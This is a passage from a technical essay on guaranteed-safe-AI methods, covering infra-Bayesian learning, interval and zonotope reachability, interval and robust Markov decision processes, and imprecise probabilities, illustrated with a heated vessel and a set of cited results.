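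Kosoy proved that for certain classes of hypotheses, including the traffic example, regret grows no faster than about the square root of *T*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total shortfall is at most 100 over 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 over a million rounds (0.001 per round). The agent's average reward therefore approaches at least the level the true model guarantees.

This measure is weaker than the usual one for a changing environment, which compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. Kosoy accepts the weaker measure in order to assume less about the world.

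A regret bound partly solves the problem of loose ranges. Suppose the class contains a wide hypothesis and a narrow one, and both are true. If an agent has low regret against every hypothesis, its average reward will be at least about as high as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis supports. The modeller can therefore include ranges of several widths without deciding in advance which is right.

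But an agent with low regret can still be unsafe. Low regret limits the total shortfall, so it permits some bad rounds, and a bandit problem assumes that each round starts afresh. An agent that destroys the vessel on the third night has no later rounds in which to recover. The algorithms also follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. They score each action by its worst case within each hypothesis, but favour actions that score well under some hypothesis they have not yet ruled out. They may therefore try an untested action in order to learn, whereas Bengio's guardrail would be more cautious about it.

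### Results from 2024 to 2026

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory from bandits to problems in which the agent moves through a sequence of states. For *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps each, they proved a regret bound of about *H*√(*S*³*AT*). The bound improved on earlier work for large *T*, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied a learner that answers each question with a set of labels. An answer counts as correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. As a bound, it has to be sound and as tight as the true hypothesis allows. For any class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over *N* rounds either stays constant, grows as √*N*, or grows as *N*, up to logarithmic factors. In the last case, no learner can do substantially better than a constant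 error rate, so someone has to choose a class that is learnable as well as broad.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a polynomial-time algorithm for one case, with regret of about √*T*, the best possible rate. In this case, the reward is a linear function of the action and the outcome, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. The possible actions and outcomes each fill a ball, and a geometric condition keeps the constraints from only touching the edge of the ball of outcomes. They also proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for them exists unless P = NP. This hardness result concerns the worst cases, and particular problems may be easier.

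Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In their main experiment, one of two arms gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the ordinary Bayesian agents started with a probability of either 1 or 99 per cent. The table shows results for agents that always took the arm they rated highest.

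| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without a good prior, but when most worlds were safe its regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent it was compared with. The Bayesian agent's prior was either right or extremely wrong. The reported figures imply an average loss of 9.6 from pulling the trapped arm and a loss of 0.4 from avoiding the better arm in a safe world. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was which would therefore also have been cautious if it gave a risky world a probability above about 4 per cent.

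Every agent also had information about the possible trap and how it worked, so the experiment did not test whether partial hypotheses protect an agent from a danger its designers left out. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, rather than at the theory's slower √*T* rate.

### Partial models in harm bounds

Bengio's programme also needs incomplete hypotheses. A full theory of the evidence will generally be too large to calculate with, as Bengio wrote in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. Bengio wants bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.

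Ordinary Bayesian learning requires every theory to predict everything, so one cannot simply combine a weather model with a model of politics. In *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen let each model be active at some times and make no prediction at others. They prove that if the set contains an accurate partial model, even without the true theory of everything, the combined predictions become accurate at the times when that model is active. They also state a result on bounding harm that holds with probability 1 − δ at those times.

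For the valve, a model could be active on mild nights and make no claims about frost. Engineers could check it separately and reuse it for other vessels. But its guarantee would not apply on a frosty night, and the model would be inaccurate if it were active every night. Burgess and Cohen present the work on a poster and give the next step as proving that their bound approaches the true probability of harm. Without that proof, the bound could be correct but too loose to use.

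### What someone still has to choose

| Choice | Cautious-theory guardrail | Infra-Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| Class of hypotheses | Must include the complete true theory, or an accurate partial one in Burgess and Cohen's version | Must include at least one true partial description, and be simple enough to learn |
| Prior | Determines how low α must be and how fast the bound tightens | Not needed for the regret bounds, though Aryal and colleagues use one within each type of world |
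| Plausibility cut-off | α, together with the tolerated failure rate δ | The algorithm derives it from the class, including a geometric limit that the modeller supplies |
| Definition of harm | A source of evidence about harm, and a limit on its probability | A known reward function, which sets the cost of harm against the value of success |

These choices give data a larger role than choosing a range does. An operator can include a worn valve as one possibility without deciding in advance whether the valve is worn. Choosing the class is the hardest, because someone has to think of frost, or at least allow for it, before any occurs. Partial hypotheses make this easier, because nobody has to know how frost affects the valve.

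The cut-off is the choice most vulnerable to pressure. A participant in the discussion of Bengio's proposal expected that if an AI system found no action safe enough, its programmer would make it less cautious until it did something useful. After ten quiet nights, the operator of the vessel could raise α from 0.009 to 0.2, which would lower the bound from 10 per cent to 1 per cent without any new observations.

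## How quickly bounds loosen when they are calculated forward

Even if someone makes all these choices well, so that every range in the world model is true of the real system, the verifier still has to calculate what those ranges imply for later times. The bounds can loosen during this calculation until they are useless.

Bounds widen partly because the system's possible states really do spread apart. If small differences double every hour, two starting points 0.1 apart are more than 100 apart after ten hours, and a sound bound has to cover both. The method of calculation can widen the bound further by including states the system cannot reach. More computing or a better method can remove this extra width, but not the real spread.

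### Arithmetic with ranges

The simplest way to calculate with bounds is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that contains it. To add two ranges, one adds the lower ends and adds the upper ends. To subtract, one takes the smallest and largest differences that any pair of values could have:

[*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*].

Each rule is sound, and a computer can apply the rules to a long formula with little computation. But the subtraction rule treats the two values as independent, even when both are the same number. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but the rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

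The loss compounds when a model runs step by step. Suppose a tank of hot water loses a tenth of its excess over room temperature every hour, so that an excess of *x* becomes *x* − 0.1*x*. The excess starts somewhere between 18 and 22 degrees. The true range narrows by a tenth each hour, and after 20 hours the tank is between 2 and 3 degrees warmer than the room. Interval arithmetic treats *x* and 0.1*x* as unrelated, so its range widens by a tenth each hour. After 20 hours, its range runs from 11 degrees colder than the room to 16 degrees warmer.

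Writing the formula as 0.9*x* fixes this, because *x* then appears only once. Long formulas rarely simplify this easily, but there are two general remedies. One is to split the range. If the computer cuts [0, 1] into ten equal pieces and calculates *x* − *x* for each, every result lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The drawback is the number of combinations, which reaches a million with ten pieces for each of six variables.

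The other remedy is to track dependence. Affine arithmetic writes *x* as 0.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and carries *e* through everything it calculates from *x*. The two copies of *e* in *x* − *x* then cancel. Multiplying two such expressions leaves a remainder that needs a new unknown, so the expressions grow longer and some of the dependence is still lost. Tracking every dependence exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

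### Sets that turn and bend

When a system has several variables, engineers often calculate its reachable set one short step at a time, starting each step from the set calculated in the previous one. The result depends on the shape they use to enclose the set.

Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, use a classic example in which the state moves in a circle around the origin. The position and speed of a frictionless weight on a spring behave this way when plotted against each other. The starting set is a square 0.1 wide, and the real set is the same square, turning without growing. Suppose the computer encloses the turned square in an upright box after every eighth of a turn. Each new box is √2 times as wide as the last, so after one full turn the width is

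0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6.

The box is now 16 times as wide as the real set, and after a second turn it would be 256 times as wide. Mathematicians call this growth the wrapping effect.

Zhang and Yap's algorithm limits the loosening by covering the final set with many small boxes, all within a chosen distance of it. When the algorithm calculated with upright boxes, it needed more and more of them as the square turned. With a method named after Rudolf Lohner, in which the enclosing shape turns with the set, it needed 85 boxes throughout the turn.

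A turning frame helps less when the set bends. In another of their examples, the starting points lie on a straight line and end up on a parabola. Any single convex shape that contains this curve must also contain a point about 0.62 away from it, even if the computer calculates the motion perfectly. Covering the curve to within 0.3 took 213 boxes, to within 0.1 took 2,389, and to within 0.02 took 46,421. Zhang and Yap prove a limit on the number of enclosures that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Longer times can also require more boxes. For one test system, ten starting boxes were enough up to time 2, but the algorithm needed 56 at time 4.

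Many tools use a shape called a zonotope as a compromise. It consists of a centre and a list of directions, and the state may move a limited amount along each direction. A linear system maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, so it causes no wrapping. According to *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), the computation needed by many methods that carry sets forward grows only polynomially with the number of variables, while the computation needed by simulation-based methods and those based on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation grows exponentially.

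But each new disturbance adds directions to the list, and merging them to save computing time loosens the set. Nonlinear systems add approximation errors, which accumulate over time. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) describes splitting zonotopes into smaller ones as a common remedy, but calculating with many pieces again takes more computing time.

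### From regions to probability intervals

A reachable set can show that harm is impossible, but in many systems harm can only be made unlikely. To bound its probability, engineers often use an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a finite number of states and gives the probability of moving from each state to every other under each action. The interval version gives only a lower and an upper limit for each of these probabilities.

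Temperatures and positions vary continuously, so engineers first divide the space of possible states into regions. One extra state stands for everything outside the modelled area, and entering it counts as failure. Each interval must hold from every point in its starting region, which makes the finite model a sound abstraction of the continuous one.

In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) show how to obtain the intervals from a known model. They divide the possible values of the random disturbance, such as wind, into pieces with known probabilities. For each piece, they calculate the set of states the system could reach in one step from anywhere in the starting region. The lower limit on the probability of moving to a given region is the total probability of the pieces whose sets lie entirely inside it. The upper limit is the total for all the pieces whose sets touch it.

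These intervals lose dependence, as interval arithmetic does. In one of the paper's examples, the disturbance has five equally likely pieces, and the next regions are numbered 1 to 6. The first piece takes the system into region 1 or 2, the second into 2 or 3, and so on up to 5 or 6. No piece is certain to lead to one particular region, so the lower limit on each region's probability is 0. The intervals therefore allow a zero probability of entering region 5 or 6, although the fifth piece takes the system there a fifth of the time.

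Gracia and Lahijanian address this by assigning a probability of one fifth to regions 5 and 6 together, so that in the worst case it can go only to those two regions. They prove that, for the same regions and disturbance pieces, the resulting bounds are at least as tight as those from intervals.

If nobody has written down the system's equations, the intervals can come from samples. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that needs only a simulator and a Lipschitz constant, which limits the factor by which the distance between two states can grow in one step under the same disturbance. If the constant is 1.15, two states 0.1 apart can be at most 0.115 apart after the step.

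For each region and action, DARSY runs the simulator many times from the centre of the region. Around each result it draws a ball large enough to contain the result from any other point in the region. If 700 of 1,000 balls lie wholly inside a next region and 760 at least touch it, the interval for the probability of moving there is roughly 0.70 to 0.76, with an extra margin at each end for sampling error. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which uses a similar method, notes that the enlarged sets can include transitions that never appear in the data, which produces intervals that start at zero.

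The extra margin has to be large because the tool guarantees with 99.9 per cent confidence that all its intervals are correct at once. Even if no ball touches a region, the upper limit on the probability of entering it is above zero. In a model with 8,000 intervals, that limit is about 1.6 per cent after 1,000 samples and 0.017 per cent after 100,000.

The 99.9 per cent figure accounts only for the chance of drawing unrepresentative samples. If the Lipschitz constant is too small, the balls are too small, and the guarantee can be false however many samples the tool draws. Badings and colleagues suggest obtaining the constant from expert knowledge, from worst-case reasoning about a model, or from data under further assumptions about smoothness. A user can therefore run the tool without equations for the system, but still has to judge how abruptly the system can change.

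### Calculating the worst case step by step

Once the intervals are in place, the verifier works backwards from the outcome. It gives the goal a value of 1 and failure a value of 0, then repeatedly updates the value of every other state *s*:

new *V*(*s*) = the largest, over actions *a*, of the smallest, over allowed distributions *μ*, of Σ *μ*(*s*′) *V*(*s*′).

The sum is over the possible next states *s*′. This is the maximin rule applied at every step, as if an opponent picked the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

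Suppose the vessel can be cool, warm or too hot after one action. The table gives the value of each next state, the probability interval for reaching it and the opponent's choice.

| Next state | Value | Interval | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.99 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Warm | 0.90 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Too hot | 0 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 |

To find these probabilities, the verifier first gives every state its lower limit, which uses up 0.751 of the total probability. It then adds what remains to the worst states first. "Too hot" rises to its upper limit of 0.01, "warm" rises to 0.35, and the last 0.04 goes to "cool". The action's value is 0.64 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.90, or about 0.949. The verifier does this for every action, keeps the best, and repeats the process until the values settle.

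Even when this calculation adds no looseness of its own, a narrow interval can become a wide one. Suppose a machine fails at each step with a probability *p* between 0.001 and 0.01. The probability of at least one failure in 100 steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰,

which is about 0.095 at the lower limit and 0.634 at the upper one. Both ends are tight, because a machine that always failed with probability 0.01 really would have a 63 per cent chance of failing within 100 steps. To prove a risk of at most 0.1, the modeller would have to lower the upper limit from 0.01 to about 0.00105. That would take better evidence about the machine, or a better machine.

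### When the worst case can change at every step

The opponent in this game can also be too powerful. Suppose harm occurs if a coin lands heads and then tails, and we know only that the coin's probability of landing heads, θ, is between 0.1 and 0.9. If θ is the same for both tosses, the probability of harm is θ(1 − θ), which is at most 0.25. An opponent who can change θ between tosses picks 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, which raises the probability of harm to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

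The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two freedoms that the opponent may have. It may be free to choose new probabilities each time the system returns to a state ("dynamic" uncertainty), or it may have to keep its first choice ("static" uncertainty). It may also be free to choose probabilities in one state without restricting its choice in another, in which case the model is "rectangular".

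For the coin, static uncertainty alone would not help. The model has to record that the first toss landed heads, so the second toss starts from a different state, and the opponent visits each state only once. Ruling out the exaggerated answer would require a link between the two states to reflect that both tosses use the same coin, and a rectangular model can't have one. But the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explain that rectangularity is what lets the standard step-by-step algorithms compute the best policies efficiently.

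Letting an unknown quantity change at every step often doesn't loosen the bounds. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes a 2005 result by Garud Iyengar that if the controller's action depends only on the current state, the opponent gains nothing from changing its choice between visits to a state. Links between different states also make no difference when the same extreme is always the worst. For example, the vessel is hottest if the heat input stays at its upper limit, and the machine is most likely to fail if its failure probability stays at its maximum. The calculation overstates the possible harm when that harm requires an unknown quantity to be high at one moment and low at another.

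Splitting helps here too. If the verifier cuts the range of biases into eight pieces, each 0.1 wide, and calculates a bound for each piece, the largest bound is 0.30. With eighty pieces it is 0.255, close to the true maximum of 0.25. But splitting the ranges of ten unknown quantities into eight pieces each would require more than a billion calculations.

The smaller bound is also valid only if the bias is fixed, and nobody can learn that from the range 0.1 to 0.9. An engineer may have good reason to treat the mass of a machine part as constant. But drivers' habits or an attacker's strategy can change, so the larger bound may be the right one for them.

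### How measurement stops the widening

The calculations so far have assumed that nobody observes the system while it runs. If the vessel's heat input varies between 1 and 3 degrees an hour and the cooling stays at 2, the range of possible temperatures widens by 2 degrees every hour. Suppose instead that a controller measures the temperature hourly and can raise the cooling to as much as 4 degrees an hour.

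With a heat input of at most 3, a simple rule then keeps the vessel safe indefinitely:

- If the temperature is 49 degrees or lower, cool by 2 degrees an hour. The vessel warms by at most 1 degree, so it is no hotter than 50 at the next reading.
- If it is above 49, cool by 4 degrees an hour. The vessel then cools by at least 1 degree.

A vessel that is at or below 50 at one reading is therefore at or below 50 at the next, however many hours pass. Without measurement, the earlier guarantee lasted only 10 hours.

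If the heat input can reach 6, no such rule exists. Even at full cooling the vessel can warm by 2 degrees an hour, so from 40 degrees it can pass 50 after 5 hours. The readings would show the temperature rising, but the controller could not add more cooling, so the vessel would need another safeguard, such as a way to cut off the heat.

Any true upper limit up to 4 supports a permanent guarantee, so the modeller doesn't have to determine whether the largest input is 2.5 or 3.9. Advocates of bounding hope to reduce the precision needed in this way, and here the reduction comes from the cooling system's spare capacity. But if the evidence is consistent with a largest input of either 3.9 or 4.1, the modeller needs nearly as much precision as a prediction would require.

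The policies DARSY produces also use feedback. At every step the controller measures the state, finds the region that contains it and takes the action chosen for that region. Uncertainty about the system's position therefore does not build up, although the chance that the system has failed still does.

This requires a good measurement of the state, which is hard to get from a camera. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, point out that reachability methods need an explicit model with few variables, and that applying them to vision-based systems also requires a detailed model of the vision system and scales poorly. They instead train neural networks to predict from recent images how likely a robot is to stay safe, then calibrate those probabilities statistically, which gives up the worst-case guarantee.

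### Sizes and run times in 2025 and 2026

Badings and colleagues tested DARSY on a laptop, using ten simulated systems with one to four variables. The table shows the probability of success DARSY could guarantee with different numbers of samples per region and action. These results use ordinary interval models, and the times include building the model and finding the policy.

| Task | States in the model | Guarantee, 1,000 samples | Guarantee, 10,000 samples | Guarantee, 100,000 samples | Success in simulation | Time with 100,000 samples |
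|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one temperature in range | 102 | 0.021 | 0.302 | 0.548 | 0.993 | 2.5 seconds |
| Keep four temperatures in range | 20,737 | 0.617 | 0.958 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 24 minutes |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | 250,501 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 21 minutes |
| Swing a pendulum upright, with Gaussian noise | 40,201 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 1.000 | 6.5 minutes |

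Every guarantee was below the success rate in simulation, as a sound lower bound should be. More samples tightened most of the guarantees a great deal, but for another task with a single temperature, the guarantee was still 0.000 after 100,000 samples. Adding limits on the probability of entering whole blocks of neighbouring regions raised it to 0.738, so most of the looseness came from the form of the model.

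Loose bounds can also lead to bad policies. With 1,000 samples, the pendulum's policy succeeded in only 11 per cent of simulated runs, probably because the verifier cannot rank actions whose worst-case values are all zero. With 100,000 samples, the policy succeeded in every run.

The tasks are short or simple compared with those of the systems guaranteed safe AI is meant for. The paper's example of a fixed-horizon safety task lasts 15 steps, while tasks such as climbing the hill end when the system reaches its goal. The models also grow very quickly as temperatures are added. With 12 slices for each temperature, two temperatures need 145 states, three need 1,729, four need 20,737, and ten would need about 62 billion.

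The model with four temperatures also needs many samples. It has 16 actions, so 100,000 samples for each region and action come to about 33 billion simulated steps. Nobody could take that many measurements in a real building, so someone has to build a simulator and decide that it resembles the building. The guarantee is then sound relative to the simulator.

With a known model, Gracia and Lahijanian could measure how much looseness came from using intervals. One test used a vehicle with three variables and 27,001 states, which had to reach a target without hitting anything. When they divided the disturbance into 37 pieces, the interval model guaranteed an average success probability of only 0.048, although 87 per cent of simulated runs succeeded. With 101 pieces, the guarantee rose to 0.479. Assigning probabilities to groups of regions, as in the example with six regions, raised it to 0.707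 and increased the total time from 13 minutes to 28. A third kind of model, with intervals for both regions and groups, did not finish within the six-hour limit.

Memory is another constraint. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), from a competition between verification tools, describes a tool, AMYTISS, that saves memory by recalculating its entries at every time step, which takes longer. Such trade-offs make larger models possible, but they don't change how fast the number of regions grows. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) considers exhaustive exploration of large state spaces impractical for open-ended settings and calls current estimates of abstraction error conservative.

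### What better proof search can tighten

A proof can bound a system without following it step by step, as Omohundro's energy limit does for a weight on a spring. The same argument works for the turning square. Its farthest corner starts about 1.051 from the origin, so the position can never exceed that distance. Enclosing the square in upright boxes instead gives a bound that grows 16-fold with every turn. The rule for the vessel with hourly readings also has a short proof that covers any number of hours.

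AI systems could search for arguments like these, and for better places to split a range, better shapes for enclosing a set, and the few dependences that matter most. Most of the looseness in the benchmark results comes from the calculation, which these searches could improve, so the results are weak evidence about how tight future bounds will be.

Delgrange proposes having a language model write the world model itself, as a program. A verifier would check the program against a specification and return counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise the program. This could save a lot of work, but a program can satisfy its specification and still describe the world wrongly. Delgrange relies on the agent's observations to reveal such errors.

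Even the best search can't prove a bound tighter than the worst case the model allows. If we know only that a machine's failure probability is between 0.001 and 0.01 per step, no valid proof can put the upper bound on its probability of failing within 100 steps below 0.634. Similarly, no proof can rule out overheating in the vessel, because its heat input can reach 6 and its cooling is at most 4.

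When an input range is wrong, a tighter calculation can do harm by removing slack that happened to cover the error. Suppose the modeller of the unattended vessel assumes a largest heat input of 3, but the heater can reach 3.1. With cooling of 2 degrees an hour, the vessel can pass 50 after about 9.1 hours. The 9-hour guarantee from the crude model with one-degree bands still holds, but the 10-hour guarantee from the exact calculation is false.

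## What sets of probabilities preserve and what they lose

If a machine fails with a probability somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01, we don't know whether it will fail or exactly how likely failure is. Guaranteed safe AI needs credal sets that represent both kinds of uncertainty on a much larger scale. Those sets must not be too wide to be useful, or narrow only because they rest on precise judgments that nobody has justified.

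The combination can work. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) describes a plane about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. The vehicle starts to the left of the runway. At each of three steps it moves one place to the right with a probability of either 50 or 75 per cent, and nobody knows which. A sensor reports the vehicle's position as "left", "on the runway" or "right". It gives the true position 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random.

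A list of possible behaviours without probabilities would include one in which the vehicle is still on the runway, so the plane could not land. Gürtler and Kaminski's program calculates that the probability of the vehicle still being there is at most about 3.6 per cent, however the driver chooses the speed. The modeller needs the two speeds and the sensor's error rate, but no probabilities for the driver's choices.

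### Lower and upper expectations

A safety specification might limit an average cost instead of a probability, so the theory works with expectations. Suppose a quantity *f* has the value *f*(ω) in outcome ω. Each distribution *p* in a credal set *P* gives it the expected value Σ *p*(ω) *f*(ω). The lower and upper expectations are the extremes:

lower *E*(*f*) = the smallest value of Σ *p*(ω) *f*(ω) for any *p* in *P*,

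upper *E*(*f*) = the largest value of Σ *p*(ω) *f*(ω) for any *p* in *P*.

If *f* is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the lowest and highest expected values of *f* over the set are the event's lower and upper probabilities. The upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen. A proof that the vessel stays below its temperature limit with probability at least 0.99 therefore also proves that it overheats with probability at most 0.01.

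In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley interpreted lower and upper expectations as prices. The lower expectation is the most a person would pay for an uncertain reward, and the upper expectation is the least they would sell it for. At prices in between, they need not buy or sell.

A credal set contains more information than a list of intervals. In the urn with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow, blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3. Every distribution in the set gives "blue or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3, because the blue and yellow marbles always total sixty. Adding the two intervals loses this constraint and gives a range from 0 to 4/3.

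Making the set convex doesn't change the lower or upper expectation, because the average of two distributions has an expected value between theirs. If the set has a finite number of corners, a computer only has to check those to find both expectations. Isaac Levi also argued for convexity on philosophical grounds.

Averaging probability distributions can destroy independence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people agree that events *X* and *Y* are independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. The average of their distributions gives each event a probability of 1/2, but it gives both together 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires. Any convex set that contains both distributions also contains this average, in which the events are dependent, even though both people believe they are independent. Making the set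 convex does not change the upper probability that both events happen, which is still 4/9.

### Choosing between actions

The distributions in a credal set can disagree about which action is best, so someone has to choose a decision rule. Infra-Bayesian agents and interval models use maximin, which picks the action with the highest lower expectation. Levi proposed a more permissive rule, E-admissibility, which allows any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set.

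Two bets from the philosopher Adam Elga show the difference. Suppose a coin's bias is wholly unknown. Bet A loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, while bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The table shows what each rule allows when someone offers both bets together.

| Choice | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Maximin | Levi's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
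| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Accept A only | −10 | 15 | −10 | No | Yes: best if heads has a probability below 0.4 |
| Accept B only | 15 | −10 | −10 | No | Yes: best if heads has a probability above 0.6 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Levi's rule permits three choices, two of which could lose 10. Choosing among them requires a further reason, which might amount to a guess about the coin. Maximin is better suited to a safety guarantee because it makes the choice without a guess.

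But maximin can do badly if the bets are offered separately. Each bet has a lower expectation of −10 on its own, while refusing has an expectation of 0. An agent that considers only the current bet therefore refuses both and gives up a certain gain of 5. Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid this, and concluded that probabilities should be precise. Critics found a rule that does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. A verifier that clears one action at a time could still have a similar problem, rejecting two actions that are safe together, such as opening a tank's inlet and its outlet.

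### When nobody knows how failures depend on each other

Suppose two safeguards each fail with a probability of at most 0.01. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the most that anyone can prove is that both fail with a probability of at most 0.01, because one might fail whenever the other does. If the failures are independent, the bound is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The general rule, when only the separate probabilities of *X* and *Y* are known, is

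max{0, *p*(*X*) + *p*(*Y*) − 1} ≤ *p*(*X* and *Y*) ≤ min{*p*(*X*), *p*(*Y*)}.

If two safeguards each fail with a probability of at most 0.01, the probability that both fail is also at most 0.01. Judging the failures to be independent lowers that limit to 0.0001, but testing each safeguard separately provides no evidence of independence. About 300 independent trials without a failure would support the limit of 0.01 for one safeguard with 95 per cent confidence. To support the limit of 0.0001 without assuming independence, engineers would need about 30,000 joint trials in which the two safeguards never failed together.

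The effect can be larger with more parts. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, each of which fails with probability 0.01, and stops working safely if six or more fail. The table compares three assumptions. In the middle row, a power cut with probability 0.001 disables every part, and failures are otherwise independent.

| Assumption | Both of two safeguards fail | Six or more of 100 parts fail |
|---|---|---|
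| Nothing about dependence | At most 0.01 | At most 0.17 |
| One common cause, with probability 0.001 | About 0.0011 | About 0.0013 |
| Independence | 0.0001 | About 0.0005 |

The credal set gives a bound of 0.17 even with no assumption about dependence, whereas a bare list of possible failures would show only that all 100 parts might fail. The middle row shows how much a rare common cause can matter. To claim that the probability of both safeguards failing is near 0.0001, an engineer has to rule out shared causes far rarer than either safeguard's own failures.

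Dependence matters much less for other specifications. If harm occurs when either safeguard fails and each fails with probability 0.01, the probability of harm is between 0.01 and 0.02 however the two failures are related, so the modeller can leave dependence out and lose little precision.

### Combining models of chance and choice

When a model mixes chance with unknown choices, its author also has to decide what each choice can depend on. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two programs that contain the same steps in a different order. In both, an adversary tries to match a fair coin. The probability of a match is exactly 1/2 if the adversary chooses before the toss, but it can be anything from 0 to 1 if the adversary chooses afterwards.

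In general, one cannot calculate the behaviour of a two-stage program from plain sets of distributions for each stage. Zilberstein and colleagues explain that convex sets make this possible because they allow for an adversary who chooses by tossing a biased coin. In the 2022 post on open agency architecture, davidad called convex sets the "canonical" structure for combining nondeterminism with probability.

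However, swapping unrelated steps can change the result that this standard structure gives. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024), which ARIA's programme helped to fund, solves this problem by giving each unknown a name. Its example is equivalent to a shop that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to buy or sell goods on a scale that may be faulty. The shop gains 10 from a fault when buying and loses 10 when selling, and nobody knows how likely a fault is. The average gain is exactly 0 if the same unknown applies to buying and selling, but can be anywhere from −5 to 5 if each has its own unknown.

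The standard method of combining the stages doesn't record that they share an unknown, so it gives the wider range. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that their method always gives a range at least as tight. But the modeller has to know that there is only one scale, and naming the unknown records that judgment but doesn't justify it.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) turns the idea into a working programming language. The language prevents two components from being combined if they use the same name by accident. Finding the exact bounds by trying every extreme takes 2ᵏ calculations for *k* unknowns, and no known method avoids exponential growth in general. The language can also calculate with intervals, which is much faster but gives −5 to 5 even for the shared scale.

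Assuming that the adversary cannot see random outcomes also avoids the problem of order. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) applies this assumption to a computer that keeps one of two memory pages in a fast cache. After each miss, the computer picks at random which page to keep. An adversary who can see the cache can request the missing page every time, but one who must write the whole list of requests in advance causes *n* misses in a row with probability only 1/2ⁿ.

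The assumption that the adversary's choice is independent of the coin can fail even if the adversary never sees the coin. Suppose the program tosses a coin and then reads the adversary's list, which begins 1, 0. If the coin shows 1, the program takes the first entry as the adversary's choice. If the coin shows 0, it uses the first entry for another task and takes the second as the choice. The choice then always matches the coin. Chen and colleagues' method tracks this kind of dependence and prevents a proof from treating the choice as independent.

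Only some unknown factors can respond to a system's random choices. The weather cannot respond to those of a cache, but an attacker might infer them from how long each request takes. Modeling both as full adversaries would be sound, but the resulting bound might be useless for a system whose safety relies on randomness.

Observations cause a further problem. Gürtler and Kaminski describe a program equivalent to a machine that is in poor condition half the time. In poor condition, it has a 75 per cent chance of causing harm and always passes inspection. Otherwise it has one of two settings, and which one is unknown. With setting one, it has a 50 per cent chance of causing harm and a 50 per cent chance of passing inspection. With setting two, both chances are 5 per cent.

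Setting one is clearly worse when considered alone. But if the machine has passed its inspection, the probability of harm is about 67 per cent with setting one and 72 per cent with setting two. Machines with setting two rarely pass, so a pass makes it more likely that the machine is in poor condition. A verifier therefore can't find each component's worst case separately and combine the results.

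### When evidence makes the range wider

New evidence can also widen a range, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second, independent coin of wholly unknown bias, and reports only whether they match. Let *b* be the probability that the second coin lands heads. Both land heads with probability *b*/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − *b*)/2, so they match with probability 1/2. Therefore

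*p*(first coin heads, given a match) = (*b*/2) ÷ (1/2) = *b*.

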